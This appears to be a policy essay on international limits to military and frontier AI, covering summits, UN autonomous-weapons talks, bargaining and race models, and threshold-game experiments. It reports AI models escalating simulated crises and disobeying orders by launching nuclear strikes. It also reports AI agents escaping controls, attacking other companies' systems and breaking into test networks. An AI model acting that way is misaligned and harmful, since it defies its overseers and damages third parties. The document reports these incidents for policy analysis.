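The Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed text, but China did not. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

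The two countries with the most advanced AI had stopped endorsing even the REAIM texts, none of which was binding. Growing military dependence on AI could explain this, but so could the change of American president, since the Trump administration had also refused to sign the Paris declaration on civilian AI.

Since 2014, governments have met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also produced the ban on blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by 2026, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations at the convention's review conference that November.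 On the day the conference opened, Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, reported that the United States and Russia looked set to resist.

The opponents largely got their way. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without promising that it would be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol, a separate treaty attached to the convention. By two in the morning on the last night, the draft mentioned only negotiating an "instrument" that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected, and by half past three the draft no longer contained the word "negotiate" or the mention of prohibitions.

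Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty and had reason to stress who was to blame, but ABC News reports the same outcome. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said in the corridors that Moscow had not given permission to agree to any negotiations. The United States also worked to weaken the text.

Activists at the conference said that drones able to choose their own targets had appeared in some conflicts but armies had not yet deployed them widely. American and Russian opposition therefore came before widespread use. Like the European powers in 1907, the two governments seem to have been protecting what they hoped to have as much as what they already had.

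Supporters could now try to negotiate elsewhere, as governments did to ban landmines in 1997. Most countries gave up a weapon that armies had used for decades, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it in 2025 because they feared a Russian invasion.

### Two understandings between leaders

The United States and China have made more progress on a much narrower subject. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to give up any equipment, and probably no leader would want to hand that decision to a machine. The statement includes no means of verification and sets no limit on AI in the systems that warn of an attack or recommend a response.

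Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments that help explain why such a rule matters. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues asked five language models to play national leaders in simulated crises. All five made the conflicts worse, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases most chose violence or nuclear weapons. In 2025, Xu and colleagues reported similar results for 12 newer models, which in some simulations disobeyed orders by launching nuclear strikes. AI has changed a lot since then, so these results are weak evidence of how the latest models would behave.

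The understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 on human involvement in military decisions may cover more than nuclear weapons. In the interview AsiaOne reports, Bessent also said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

It is unclear which decisions the understanding covers, and nobody has explained what a human must do. Officers might have to approve every target, approve the whole operation, or only be able to stop it. If "major military operation" means the whole campaign, a single decision to start the war in Iran would have satisfied the rule, and software could have chosen all 1,000 targets on the first day. If an officer had to approve each target, the rule might still have allowed an approval every 86 seconds, which is hardly enough time to check whether a building is a school.

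It is also unclear which technology the understanding covers. Bessent called the technology "SI", for super intelligence, but BigGo Finance reports that the two leaders did not discuss a specific definition. A Chinese official might reasonably ask whether the simple image-recognition software in a cheap drone counts. Neither government has said how it would check the other's conduct, or whether it would make an exception for defences against incoming missiles, which sometimes have to fire faster than a person can react.

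### Giving up a tool or changing how to use it

Military dependence on AI is the greatest threat to limits on capability, which restrict what a state may build or own. A ban on AI targeting would force the United States to retrain staff, replace software and accept slower operations, and Palantir would lose a large contract. The United States would also have to trust that China had complied, because inspectors could hardly check without seeing how Chinese forces plan to fight. Both problems would get worse with each further year of use.

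A training limit would require less of today's armed forces. If it allowed people to keep running existing models, as Barnett proposes, Maven could continue much as before. Commanders would lose only the better models they hoped to get later, but judging by 1907 and the Geneva talks, that could be enough to make them object. The more serious danger is that they would demand an exemption for military data centres, and a rival could never be sure what was happening inside those centres.

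Armies' dependence on AI hinders limits on how they use it less than other kinds of limits, because they can keep their tools and promise to use them more carefully. The Pentagon could accept a rule about human involvement quite easily, since its policy already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

Governments find it easier to promise limits on how they will use a weapon than to keep those promises during a war. In the early twentieth century, they tried to restrict the use of submarines and bombers without banning either. Scharre and Lamberth found that this restraint broke down once commanders saw how hard it was to follow the rules in combat. They think states held back mostly because they feared retaliation. At first, Hitler avoided bombing British cities because he expected Britain to respond in kind, as it did after German bombers hit London by mistake.

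Fear of retaliation deters countries from breaking a rule only if the victim can tell that the rule was broken. People on the ground can see that a city was bombed, but not whether a person or a program chose the target. The United States and China could therefore keep signing rules about human involvement for years while their forces came to rely on AI, and neither would have a good way to tell whether the other was complying.

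## Is agreement easier while nobody knows who will lead?

The governments that opposed rules on autonomous weapons were partly protecting an advantage they expected but did not yet have. A government that cannot tell whether it will have the advantage may be easier to persuade. Some advocates of an early AI agreement rely on this idea, which comes from political philosophy.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing their own wealth, talents or position. Behind this "veil of ignorance", nobody could rig the rules because nobody would know which ones to favour. The economist James Buchanan relied instead on ordinary uncertainty about the future, as Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) explains. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan pointed out that people know who they are but often cannot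 predict how a rule will affect them over many years. The more general a rule is, and the longer it lasts, the harder its effects are to predict. This is called the veil of uncertainty. For example, two farmers can agree more easily on how to share water in a drought if neither knows whose well will dry up first. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals* accepts that this veil widens the scope for agreement but leaves open whether it could make agreement unanimous.

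The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to treaties. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), he asked why governments set up joint rules for some cross-border problems but not for others that look similar. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), he distinguished the two veils. Rawls's people do not know their roles, while real negotiators know theirs but cannot foresee how an institution will affect their interests. In *Sugaring off* (2012), a retrospective on this work, Young listed ten lasting lessons, including that high uncertainty changes the usual calculation of costs and benefits.

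A country that both causes a problem and suffers from it is in a similar position. Young noted that this was true of West Germany and acid rain, which made the problem easier to negotiate in Europe than in North America.

### An even bet and a lopsided one

The argument has four premises when applied to frontier AI. Neither the United States nor China can predict which of them will lead. Each would lose more by trailing than it would gain by leading. Their estimates of their own chances are consistent, so if one expects to win, the other expects to lose. The agreement would hold even after a leader emerged. If all four are true, both governments should prefer a limit now to a gamble on who will lead.

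Suppose two countries each value leading at 60, trailing at −80, and a deal that keeps them level at 0. If each has an even chance of leading, its expected value without a deal is (60 − 80) / 2 = −10, so both sign.

| Chance that A will lead | A expects from racing | B expects from racing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10 | −10 | Both sign |
| 55% | −3 | −17 | Both sign |
| 60% | +4 | −24 | A refuses |
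| 70% | +18 | −38 | A refuses |

A is no longer willing to sign once its chance of leading passes about 57 per cent, so the deal can fail while it is still uncertain who will lead.

Now suppose that each government puts its own chance at 60 per cent. They cannot both be right, but both expect +4 and both refuse. Uncertainty therefore helps only if it makes governments doubt that they will lead. If each instead assumes that its own companies will probably win, uncertainty can prevent a deal that accurate information would have allowed.

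Mutual optimism is also harder to overcome than a known lead. If the odds are known to be 70–30 in A's favour, B could offer A trade concessions worth 25. A would prefer these to the 18 it expects from racing, and B would rather give up 25 than the 38 it expects to lose. When each believes it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, each wants concessions from the other, so no transfer between them can help.

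Agreement also depends on how the gain from leading compares with the loss from trailing. If leading brought a gain of 80 and trailing a loss of only 60, each country would expect to gain 10 at even odds, and both would race even without knowing who was ahead.

Negotiations over deep-sea mining followed roughly the pattern in the table. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the international seabed the common heritage of mankind, and no state voted against it. By 1982 American companies were among the leaders in mining technology, and the United States voted against the Law of the Sea Convention, mainly because of its mining rules. But Ronald Reagan had since become president and also disliked the convention for ideological reasons, so the clearer American advantage may explain only part of the refusal.

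### Promises that a future leader cannot make

If B can compensate A for giving up a likely lead, it is not obvious why a known lead should ever prevent a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon similarly asked why states fight when both would do better to settle. One answer is that each side has private information and a reason to bluff. Another is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have reason to break it. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power can make deals fail this way even when both sides have full information.

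Suppose A and B share benefits worth 100 a year for five years. Either can start a fight in which each loses 20 and the winner takes all the benefits from then on. Each has an even chance of winning today, but from next year B would win 90 per cent of the time. Fighting now is worth 230 to A, which is half of 500, less the 20 lost in the fight. If A waits, it can get at most 100 this year. B could then get 340 of the remaining 400 by fighting, so it would not accept less, and A would get at most 60. Since waiting is worth at most 160 to A, it fights now, although both would do better if B could commit to giving A a larger share later.

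If the shift were slower, with B's chance rising only to 60 per cent, A could get up to 280 by waiting, so the two could settle. They could also settle if the dispute were shorter. Over two years, A would get 80 by fighting and up to 130 by waiting. Tingley likewise concludes that when power is shifting, a longer future together makes conflict more likely, because the declining side has more to lose.

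With AI, the "fight" could be an all-out race, sabotage of data centres or an attempt to cut off a rival's chips. A country that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to act early, because the likely leader cannot credibly promise to treat its rival well once it has won. A training limit could solve the problem by preventing the shift in power, so nobody would have to rely on the leader's promises. But if one side kept adding chips during the limit, it could break the agreement later from a much stronger position, and the limit would only have postponed the commitment problem.

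### Why a long future can delay a deal

An agreement can also be harder to reach if states expect it to last. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation into two stages. States first bargain over which of several deals to adopt, and then have to stop each other from cheating. When they expect a deal to last, cheating is less attractive because the cheater would lose many years of cooperation. But better terms are also worth more, so each state has a stronger reason to hold out in the hope that the other gives in.

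Fearon gives an example in which leaders value each year's benefits 10 per cent less than the previous year's. In the model's slowest outcome, they reach agreement after one year on average. If the discount were only 2 per cent, the same formula would give an average of five years.

Fearon uses this to explain part of the early Cold War. In June 1955 US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought this advantage gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles knew the arms race was costly but thought the Soviet Union would have to give in first. An American official today could reason the same way about computing power.

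Brennan and Buchanan thought that a durable rule would make agreement easier because they assumed negotiators cannot tell which terms will favour them. Fearon's model, in which negotiators can tell, implies that a durable rule would cause more delay. In negotiations over a training limit, both governments would know quite a lot about which terms favour them. Equal caps on total computing power would take more from the United States, which has far more chips, while a cap on the size of each training run would let it keep more of that advantage. Negotiators would see this from the start, so uncertainty would do little to stop them from holding out for better terms.

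A closing window for cooperation could make states settle faster. In Fearon's model, states hold out for less time if the benefits of cooperation will soon disappear. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. But in the later Uruguay Round, negotiators let such deadlines pass three times. If Washington and Beijing both believed that inspectors would lose track of chips within a few years, they would have less reason to wait for better terms. If they thought inspectors had already lost track, they would have no reason to bargain seriously.

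### What rivals know about each other

Governments may be uncertain about a rival's current abilities as well as its future ones. Specialists disagree about whether this uncertainty is dangerous. Two essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, take opposite sides on this question as it applies to the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work.

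Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives. States that cannot see each other's progress tend to assume the worst, so a faster, more open race could be safer than a slow, secret one. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Kreps's argument for openness is about what each country can do now, so it does not directly contradict the idea that uncertainty about the future helps negotiators.

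Mathematical models give some support to both concerns. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

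The table applies their formulas to two teams. "Bitter" rivals think the other team's success is as bad as a disaster, while "milder" rivals think it is half as good as their own. Giving up safety matters more when ability ranges only from 0 to 1, because it can then make up for any lack of skill.

| Rivalry and range of ability | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
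|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter, 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Bitter, 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Milder, 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Milder, 0 to 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row of the table, the chance of disaster is lowest when neither team knows its own ability or its rival's. When both teams know both abilities, the leader takes more risks with safety if its rival is close behind. When each team knows only its own ability, the weaker teams take the risks, and a weak team can win only if the other is weak too. Which of these last two situations is more dangerous depends on how bitter the rivalry is and how much skill matters.

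*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race, so the team with the higher score does not always win. A race is more "decisive" when small leads matter more. Under the paper's formula, a team that is 0.1 ahead has a 52 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65 per cent at 6, and 99 per cent at 50. In the main illustration, letting both sides see each other's ability reduces the danger when decisiveness is below 6 and increases it above that. Complete ignorance is again at least as safe as each side knowing only its own ability.

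Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War cases. In 1957 the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Better information would probably have slowed that race. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the United States could see that the two countries were close, and it launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. The researchers chose these cases to show how the model works, so the cases are not an independent test of it.

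Complete ignorance about capabilities is unrealistic for AI in 2026, since developers know at least how well their own systems perform. The race models also predict how carefully rivals would race, not whether they would sign a treaty. If both governments learned that they were level and that a race would be very dangerous, they could have good reason to sign.

Enforcing a treaty also requires information, such as an inspector's count of a country's chips, that would give its rival a better idea of who would win if the agreement collapsed. Negotiators could reduce this problem by agreeing on the terms before they exchange such details, but they could not avoid it completely, because the number of chips is itself good evidence of who would lead.

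### How a race hardens

A race can become harder to stop even if neither side's original interests change, because leaders who have promised victory may find it hard to defend an agreement that leaves both sides level. The Trump administration presented its July 2025 action plan as a way to win the AI race. *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the plan for assuming a single finish line and a single victor.

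*Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes how one government's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another. American chip controls and any Chinese response to them can each give the other side more evidence that it was right to prepare for the worst.

People who favour racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that a country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race too. If they are right, a government that treats its rival's choice as fixed will underestimate the benefits of restraint. But restraint helps only if the rival notices it and is willing to respond, and secrecy makes both less likely.

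*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research. It also suggests that officials could come to accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control over AI if the alternative was falling behind.

The belief that AI will soon do most AI research could intensify the race further. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the period from when AI can automate software engineering for machine learning to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, when a lab uses half of its computing power for capability research and 5 per cent for safety.

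A small lead could grow much larger in that time. Suppose two labs each advance one step a month, and one is four months ahead. After the leader automates its research, it advances one step a month for the first four months, two a month for the next four, and four a month for the four after that. At the end of that year, it is 28 steps past the point where it automated its research. Its rival, which reaches that point four months later and speeds up in the same way, is 12 steps past it. The rival is still four months behind, but the gap has grown from four steps to 16.

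Whether a 16-step gap would be decisive depends on what the leader could do with it in those four months. In another essay in the RAND collection, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy a well-prepared nuclear rival's weapons or block its retaliation completely. If so, trailing in AI would be less dangerous than many people fear. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first, even if that expectation was wrong.

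The same belief also reduces uncertainty about who will lead. Officials who expect leads to come and go may put the odds of being ahead in five years close to even, whoever is ahead today. But if they think a small lead will soon become permanent, today's leader may raise its estimate of its own chances from 55 to 75 per cent. In the earlier example, that would be enough to make it refuse the deal.

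*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes the risk of training a stronger model from the risk of keeping an existing one in use. A 1 per cent risk each month becomes about 11 per cent over a year. A leader might therefore argue against stopping halfway, because a pause would leave a dangerous model running for longer. That argument is weak if governments can also restrict how developers use the model, or if they agree to stop before anyone builds it.

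### How uncertain is the lead in late 2026?

The United States has a small lead in frontier models. The 2026 estimates put the best downloadable Chinese models about three to seven months behind the leading public American ones. *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in January 2026, describes the American lead as narrower than it once appeared. It finds the difference between the best models already marginal for tasks such as summarising documents or writing routine code.

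American companies control several times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which suggests a more durable advantage. An American official could therefore reasonably put the country's chance of leading in frontier models well above 57 per cent. Trump's wish to preserve the American lead also fits the lopsided bet better than the even one. Countries negotiating a training limit would already have a good idea of who is likely to lead.

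It is harder to tell who will lead in other areas. *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that the two countries could each lead in different parts of AI, with American companies ahead in the most advanced services and Chinese ones spreading cheaper models and putting AI into machines and factories. This could encourage modesty, but it could also make both sides confident of winning, if Americans think the best model will decide the contest while Chinese officials think factories and robots will. On the other hand, two countries with different strengths have more to trade with each other.

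*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a trade in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous technology. When leading is very valuable, this trade prevents a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A country that is a few months behind may prefer to try to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard in a moderate rivalry waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, while a capable laggard in a bitter rivalry may not wait. China is a capable laggard, so the bitterness of its rivalry with the United States could matter as much as the size of the gap.

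Governments are least certain which side an agreement will benefit when the agreement demands little. Neither the American nor the Chinese government knows whose model will be the first to escape its developer's control and cause damage abroad. Either might need a warning from the other, which may help explain why they agreed on an incident channel in September 2026 but not on a limit.

Uncertainty about which country will lead has not fallen steadily. The odds may be closer to even than they seemed a few years ago, because Chinese developers have narrowed the gap in models and American sales of advanced chips could help them narrow it further. Closer odds would make a training limit easier to agree on, if American officials accept them and Chinese officials do not become overconfident. But if one country automated AI research first, its lead could become obvious to both within a year.

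## Will clearer risks make agreement easier later?

Governments don't know how dangerous frontier AI is or who will lead its development. Uncertainty about who will lead can sometimes help negotiators, but uncertainty about the danger gives each government a reason to delay commitments that require sacrifice. People who favour waiting expect researchers to reduce this second uncertainty. They think governments could then agree on a training limit more easily and design it better.

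### The case for waiting

Shared evidence leaves governments with less to argue about. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of experts who agree on how a problem works and whose advice governments trust. Haas had studied the 1970s plan to clean up the Mediterranean, which both Israel and several Arab states joined. Algeria first opposed pollution controls because it thought they would slow its industry, but came to support them after marine scientists gained influence in its government. If American and Chinese experts agreed on what makes a model dangerous, each government could rely on its own advisers instead of having to trust its rival.

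Later rules may also fit the danger better. Negotiators writing a treaty in 2023 would probably have capped the compute used for training. Developers have since made models more capable by letting them work longer on each question, which a training cap does not prevent. Barnett warns that this method, called inference scaling, may force governments to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them.

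Acting early on a mistaken view of the risks can also mean losing benefits. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. One company's nine-month delay did little harm, but a treaty banning every model of that size could have blocked years of useful work.

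Leaders must also justify the costs of an agreement. If a country's pension funds own AI bonds, its finance minister could defend the losses more easily by pointing to an accident than to a forecast.

### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House expects a durable system to emerge perhaps only when the political costs of inaction "clearly exceed the costs of coordination". One reason it gives is that governments need a shared basic assessment of risk before they can agree, and they lack one, partly because companies do most of the testing and have commercial reasons to withhold the results. In March 2026 Chatham House thought AI was still a peripheral concern for decision-makers, but expected that to change within two years.

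Nuclear history partly supports this view. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents. They moved quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on such notices the year before. A convention on reactor safety followed only in 1994. Similarly, Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests two months later, but had been negotiating about tests since 1958.

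A crisis therefore seems to lead quickly to a warning system, but it leads quickly to limits only where negotiators have already done much of the work. An eight-year wait would be disastrous for a training limit because, at the middle estimate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 100 million in that time.

Chesterman and Hall, who both served on the UN's advisory body on AI, argue in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026) that governments that wait for the first AI crisis will already have failed. They want willing states to start an international agency that would maintain a global evidence base and support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents. They also worry that public concern will fade if nobody uses it to build institutions. Their claim that prevention is almost always cheaper than repair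 leaves out precautions against disasters that would never have happened. But the agency would also help people who want to wait, since governments can't learn much from waiting if nobody collects the evidence.

### What is it worth to keep a choice open?

In economics, option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop a natural area. If developers can never restore it, and people may later learn that it was more valuable than they thought, there is an extra reason to leave it alone for now. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that cannot recover the cost of a factory may do better to wait to build it, even if it expects the factory to make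 a profit.

Both arguments are for delaying whichever step can't be undone. For AI, that could be a release or a ban, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a new class of models is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and everyone will know which after a year. Harmless models bring a country a benefit of 100. Dangerous ones do it 150 worth of harm, or 20 if the government can withdraw them after the first year. If the government bans the models and lifts the ban once they prove harmless, the country gets 90, because it has lost a year of benefits.

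| What the government can undo | Expected value of allowing the models now | Expected value of banning them now |
|---|---|---|
| Only the release | 40 | 0 |
| Only the ban | −25 | 45 |
| Both | 40 | 45 |
| Neither | −25 | 0 |

The odds are the same in every row, but the government should allow the models if it can undo only the release and ban them if it can undo only the ban. A chatbot that runs on its developer's own computers is close to the first case, because the developer can switch it off. A catastrophically dangerous model with downloadable weights is close to the second.

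A temporary ban can do permanent harm. Patients might die waiting for a medicine that better AI would have helped researchers find sooner, and a country that stopped while its rival cheated might never catch up. The case for early restraint is therefore strongest when a ban covers models that could do irreversible damage, inspectors can verify compliance, and governments can lift the ban.

David Collingridge described the general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time they see the harms, the technology is so widespread that change is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British commission on the motor car that thought the worst problem was dust from unpaved roads. He advised people to prefer decisions they could correct cheaply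 later.

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads, applies a similar idea to AI and calls it the "evidence dilemma". More than 100 independent experts contributed to the 2026 edition. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains that governments cannot always wait for perfect evidence, but acting on too little has its own risks. The dilemma is sharper for AI than it was for cars because AI can change substantially while researchers are still studying the last version.

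### Ten players and a disaster

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg used a laboratory game to test whether better evidence would help people cooperate. They had climate change in mind, but the game could represent any disaster that a group can prevent only by making enough effort together.

Ten students each received €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pot. Each could buy ten chips at 10 cents and ten more at €1. Every chip in the pot paid each player 5 cents. If the pot fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15, which the organisers took from a separate €20 fund if necessary. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and announced how much they would give, but they did not have to keep their promises.

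With a threshold of 150 chips, each player's equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If everyone paid, each player finished with €12.50, not counting the separate fund. If nobody paid, each finished with a loss of €4.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) compared four versions of this game, in which players knew both the threshold and the loss, only one of them, or neither. When they knew the threshold, groups usually avoided disaster, even if they were unsure how large the loss would be. When they knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed.

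In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then tested how precisely players needed to know the threshold. They compared five ranges, all centred on 150, with ten groups for each. A computer picked the actual threshold at random after everyone had paid.

| Possible threshold, in chips | Expected loss from holding back one €1 chip | Groups that made sure of avoiding disaster | Players who gave at least what they had promised |
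|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The second column explains the collapse. Suppose the other players are paying enough for the group to reach the top of the range. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves 95 cents, net of the 5 cents it would have paid back. When the range is ten chips wide, holding back adds a 10 per cent chance of losing €15, an expected loss of €1.50, so a selfish player pays. When the range is 20 chips wide, the expected loss is only 75 cents, so a selfish player holds back. The saving and the expected loss are equal when the range is about 15.8 chips wide.

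The groups behaved much as this calculation predicts. With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that did not guarantee safety still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. With a range of 140 to 160, guaranteeing safety required only five more chips from the whole group, but disaster occurred every time. With the widest range, only one group reduced the risk at all, by 7 per cent.

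### A warning halfway through

Real governments would decide more than once, and they might learn more along the way. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 40 groups of six players had ten rounds to contribute towards a threshold. Each player started with $40 and would lose 90 per cent of what remained if the group missed the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and after the fifth round some of these received a surprise warning that narrowed the range.

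| What the players knew | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | 61% |

Unlike a vague warning, a precise one probably helped, but the improvement from 42 to 61 per cent could be due to chance because there were only ten groups in each condition. Even after the precise warning, only two of the ten groups paid the $132 that would have guaranteed safety.

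The same researchers then tested a warning that the danger was closer than the players had thought. In Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, 750 people played in groups of five. Some groups expected a threshold of around 100 tokens and learned halfway through that it was around 150. They gave much more afterwards, but most had too much left to contribute. Only 28 per cent of them reached 150 after a fairly precise warning and 36 per cent after a very precise one, compared with 64 per cent of groups that had known from the start that the threshold was 150.

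### What carries over to AI

Nobody can locate the danger point for AI to within 10 per cent. Developers cannot be sure what a model will be able to do before they train it. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for much better tools to measure the safety of advanced systems. The experiments suggest that a study showing which models could cause a catastrophe may do more for cooperation than another study showing that AI could be catastrophic.

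The size of the loss still matters, because the dividing line in the game is the loss divided by what a player saves on each chip. If the loss had been €150, the last chip would have been worth paying for even with a range of 100 to 200. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test a loss that large. But leaders who truly believed that AI could kill everyone might have reason to hold back even with only a rough idea of where the danger lies.

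The game also makes cooperation look easier than it would be in an AI race. Players' contributions are pooled, so one who gives more can make up for one who gives less, but a single AI developer could cause the disaster however careful the others were. Players also gain no power over each other by approaching the threshold, whereas a country with a nearly catastrophic model might have a great advantage.

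However, the players had no way to punish anyone who broke a promise. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when fear of the threshold is too weak, countries need to create their own penalties, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. Better evidence and stronger enforcement can partly replace each other, so an AI treaty with good inspections and penalties could work with poorer knowledge of the danger than one that relied on fear alone.

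### The warnings of 2026

The year 2026 is a rough test of the case for waiting, because the evidence of danger became much clearer within a few months. In April Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because it was so good at hacking. According to an update to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, began escaping their controls inside OpenAI in May. In July OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The public learned in August that the events were much worse than OpenAI had first implied.

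In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Hyams, 2026, *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*). A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) summarises two reasons he gave: AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it, and existing models already behave badly enough to cause a catastrophe, though they are not yet capable of causing one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk endorsed the call. Google then announced that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May.

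OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice. Axios reported in August that the company would pause some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access.

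On 1 December, UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra typically did it for $168. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

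### Did the warnings move governments?

| Date in 2026 | Warning or incident | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | |
| May | | Trump and Xi agree to hold AI talks |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | |
| 8–13 September | Coxon resigns and Amodei calls for a slowdown | |
| 20 September | OpenAI begins its second pause | |
| 23–25 September | | Washington and Beijing announce a dialogue and an incident channel |
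| 16–19 November | | Washington tightens chip controls, and the two presidents agree a military norm |
| 1 December | UK AISI reports its cyber results | |

The summer's incidents cannot have caused the talks, because Trump and Xi had already agreed to them in May. Mythos might have caused them, but the two governments had other reasons to meet, and neither announced that it was responding to the model. The December cyber results came after both summits, so they cannot have prompted either one.

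The warnings probably affected what the presidents discussed in September. The Atlantic Council credits concern about catastrophic risk with putting AI at the top of the agenda. An incident channel is a natural response to a summer in which models attacked other companies, and governments also adopted one first after Chernobyl. But the United States had another reason to want one, since it treated AI incidents mainly as national security threats.

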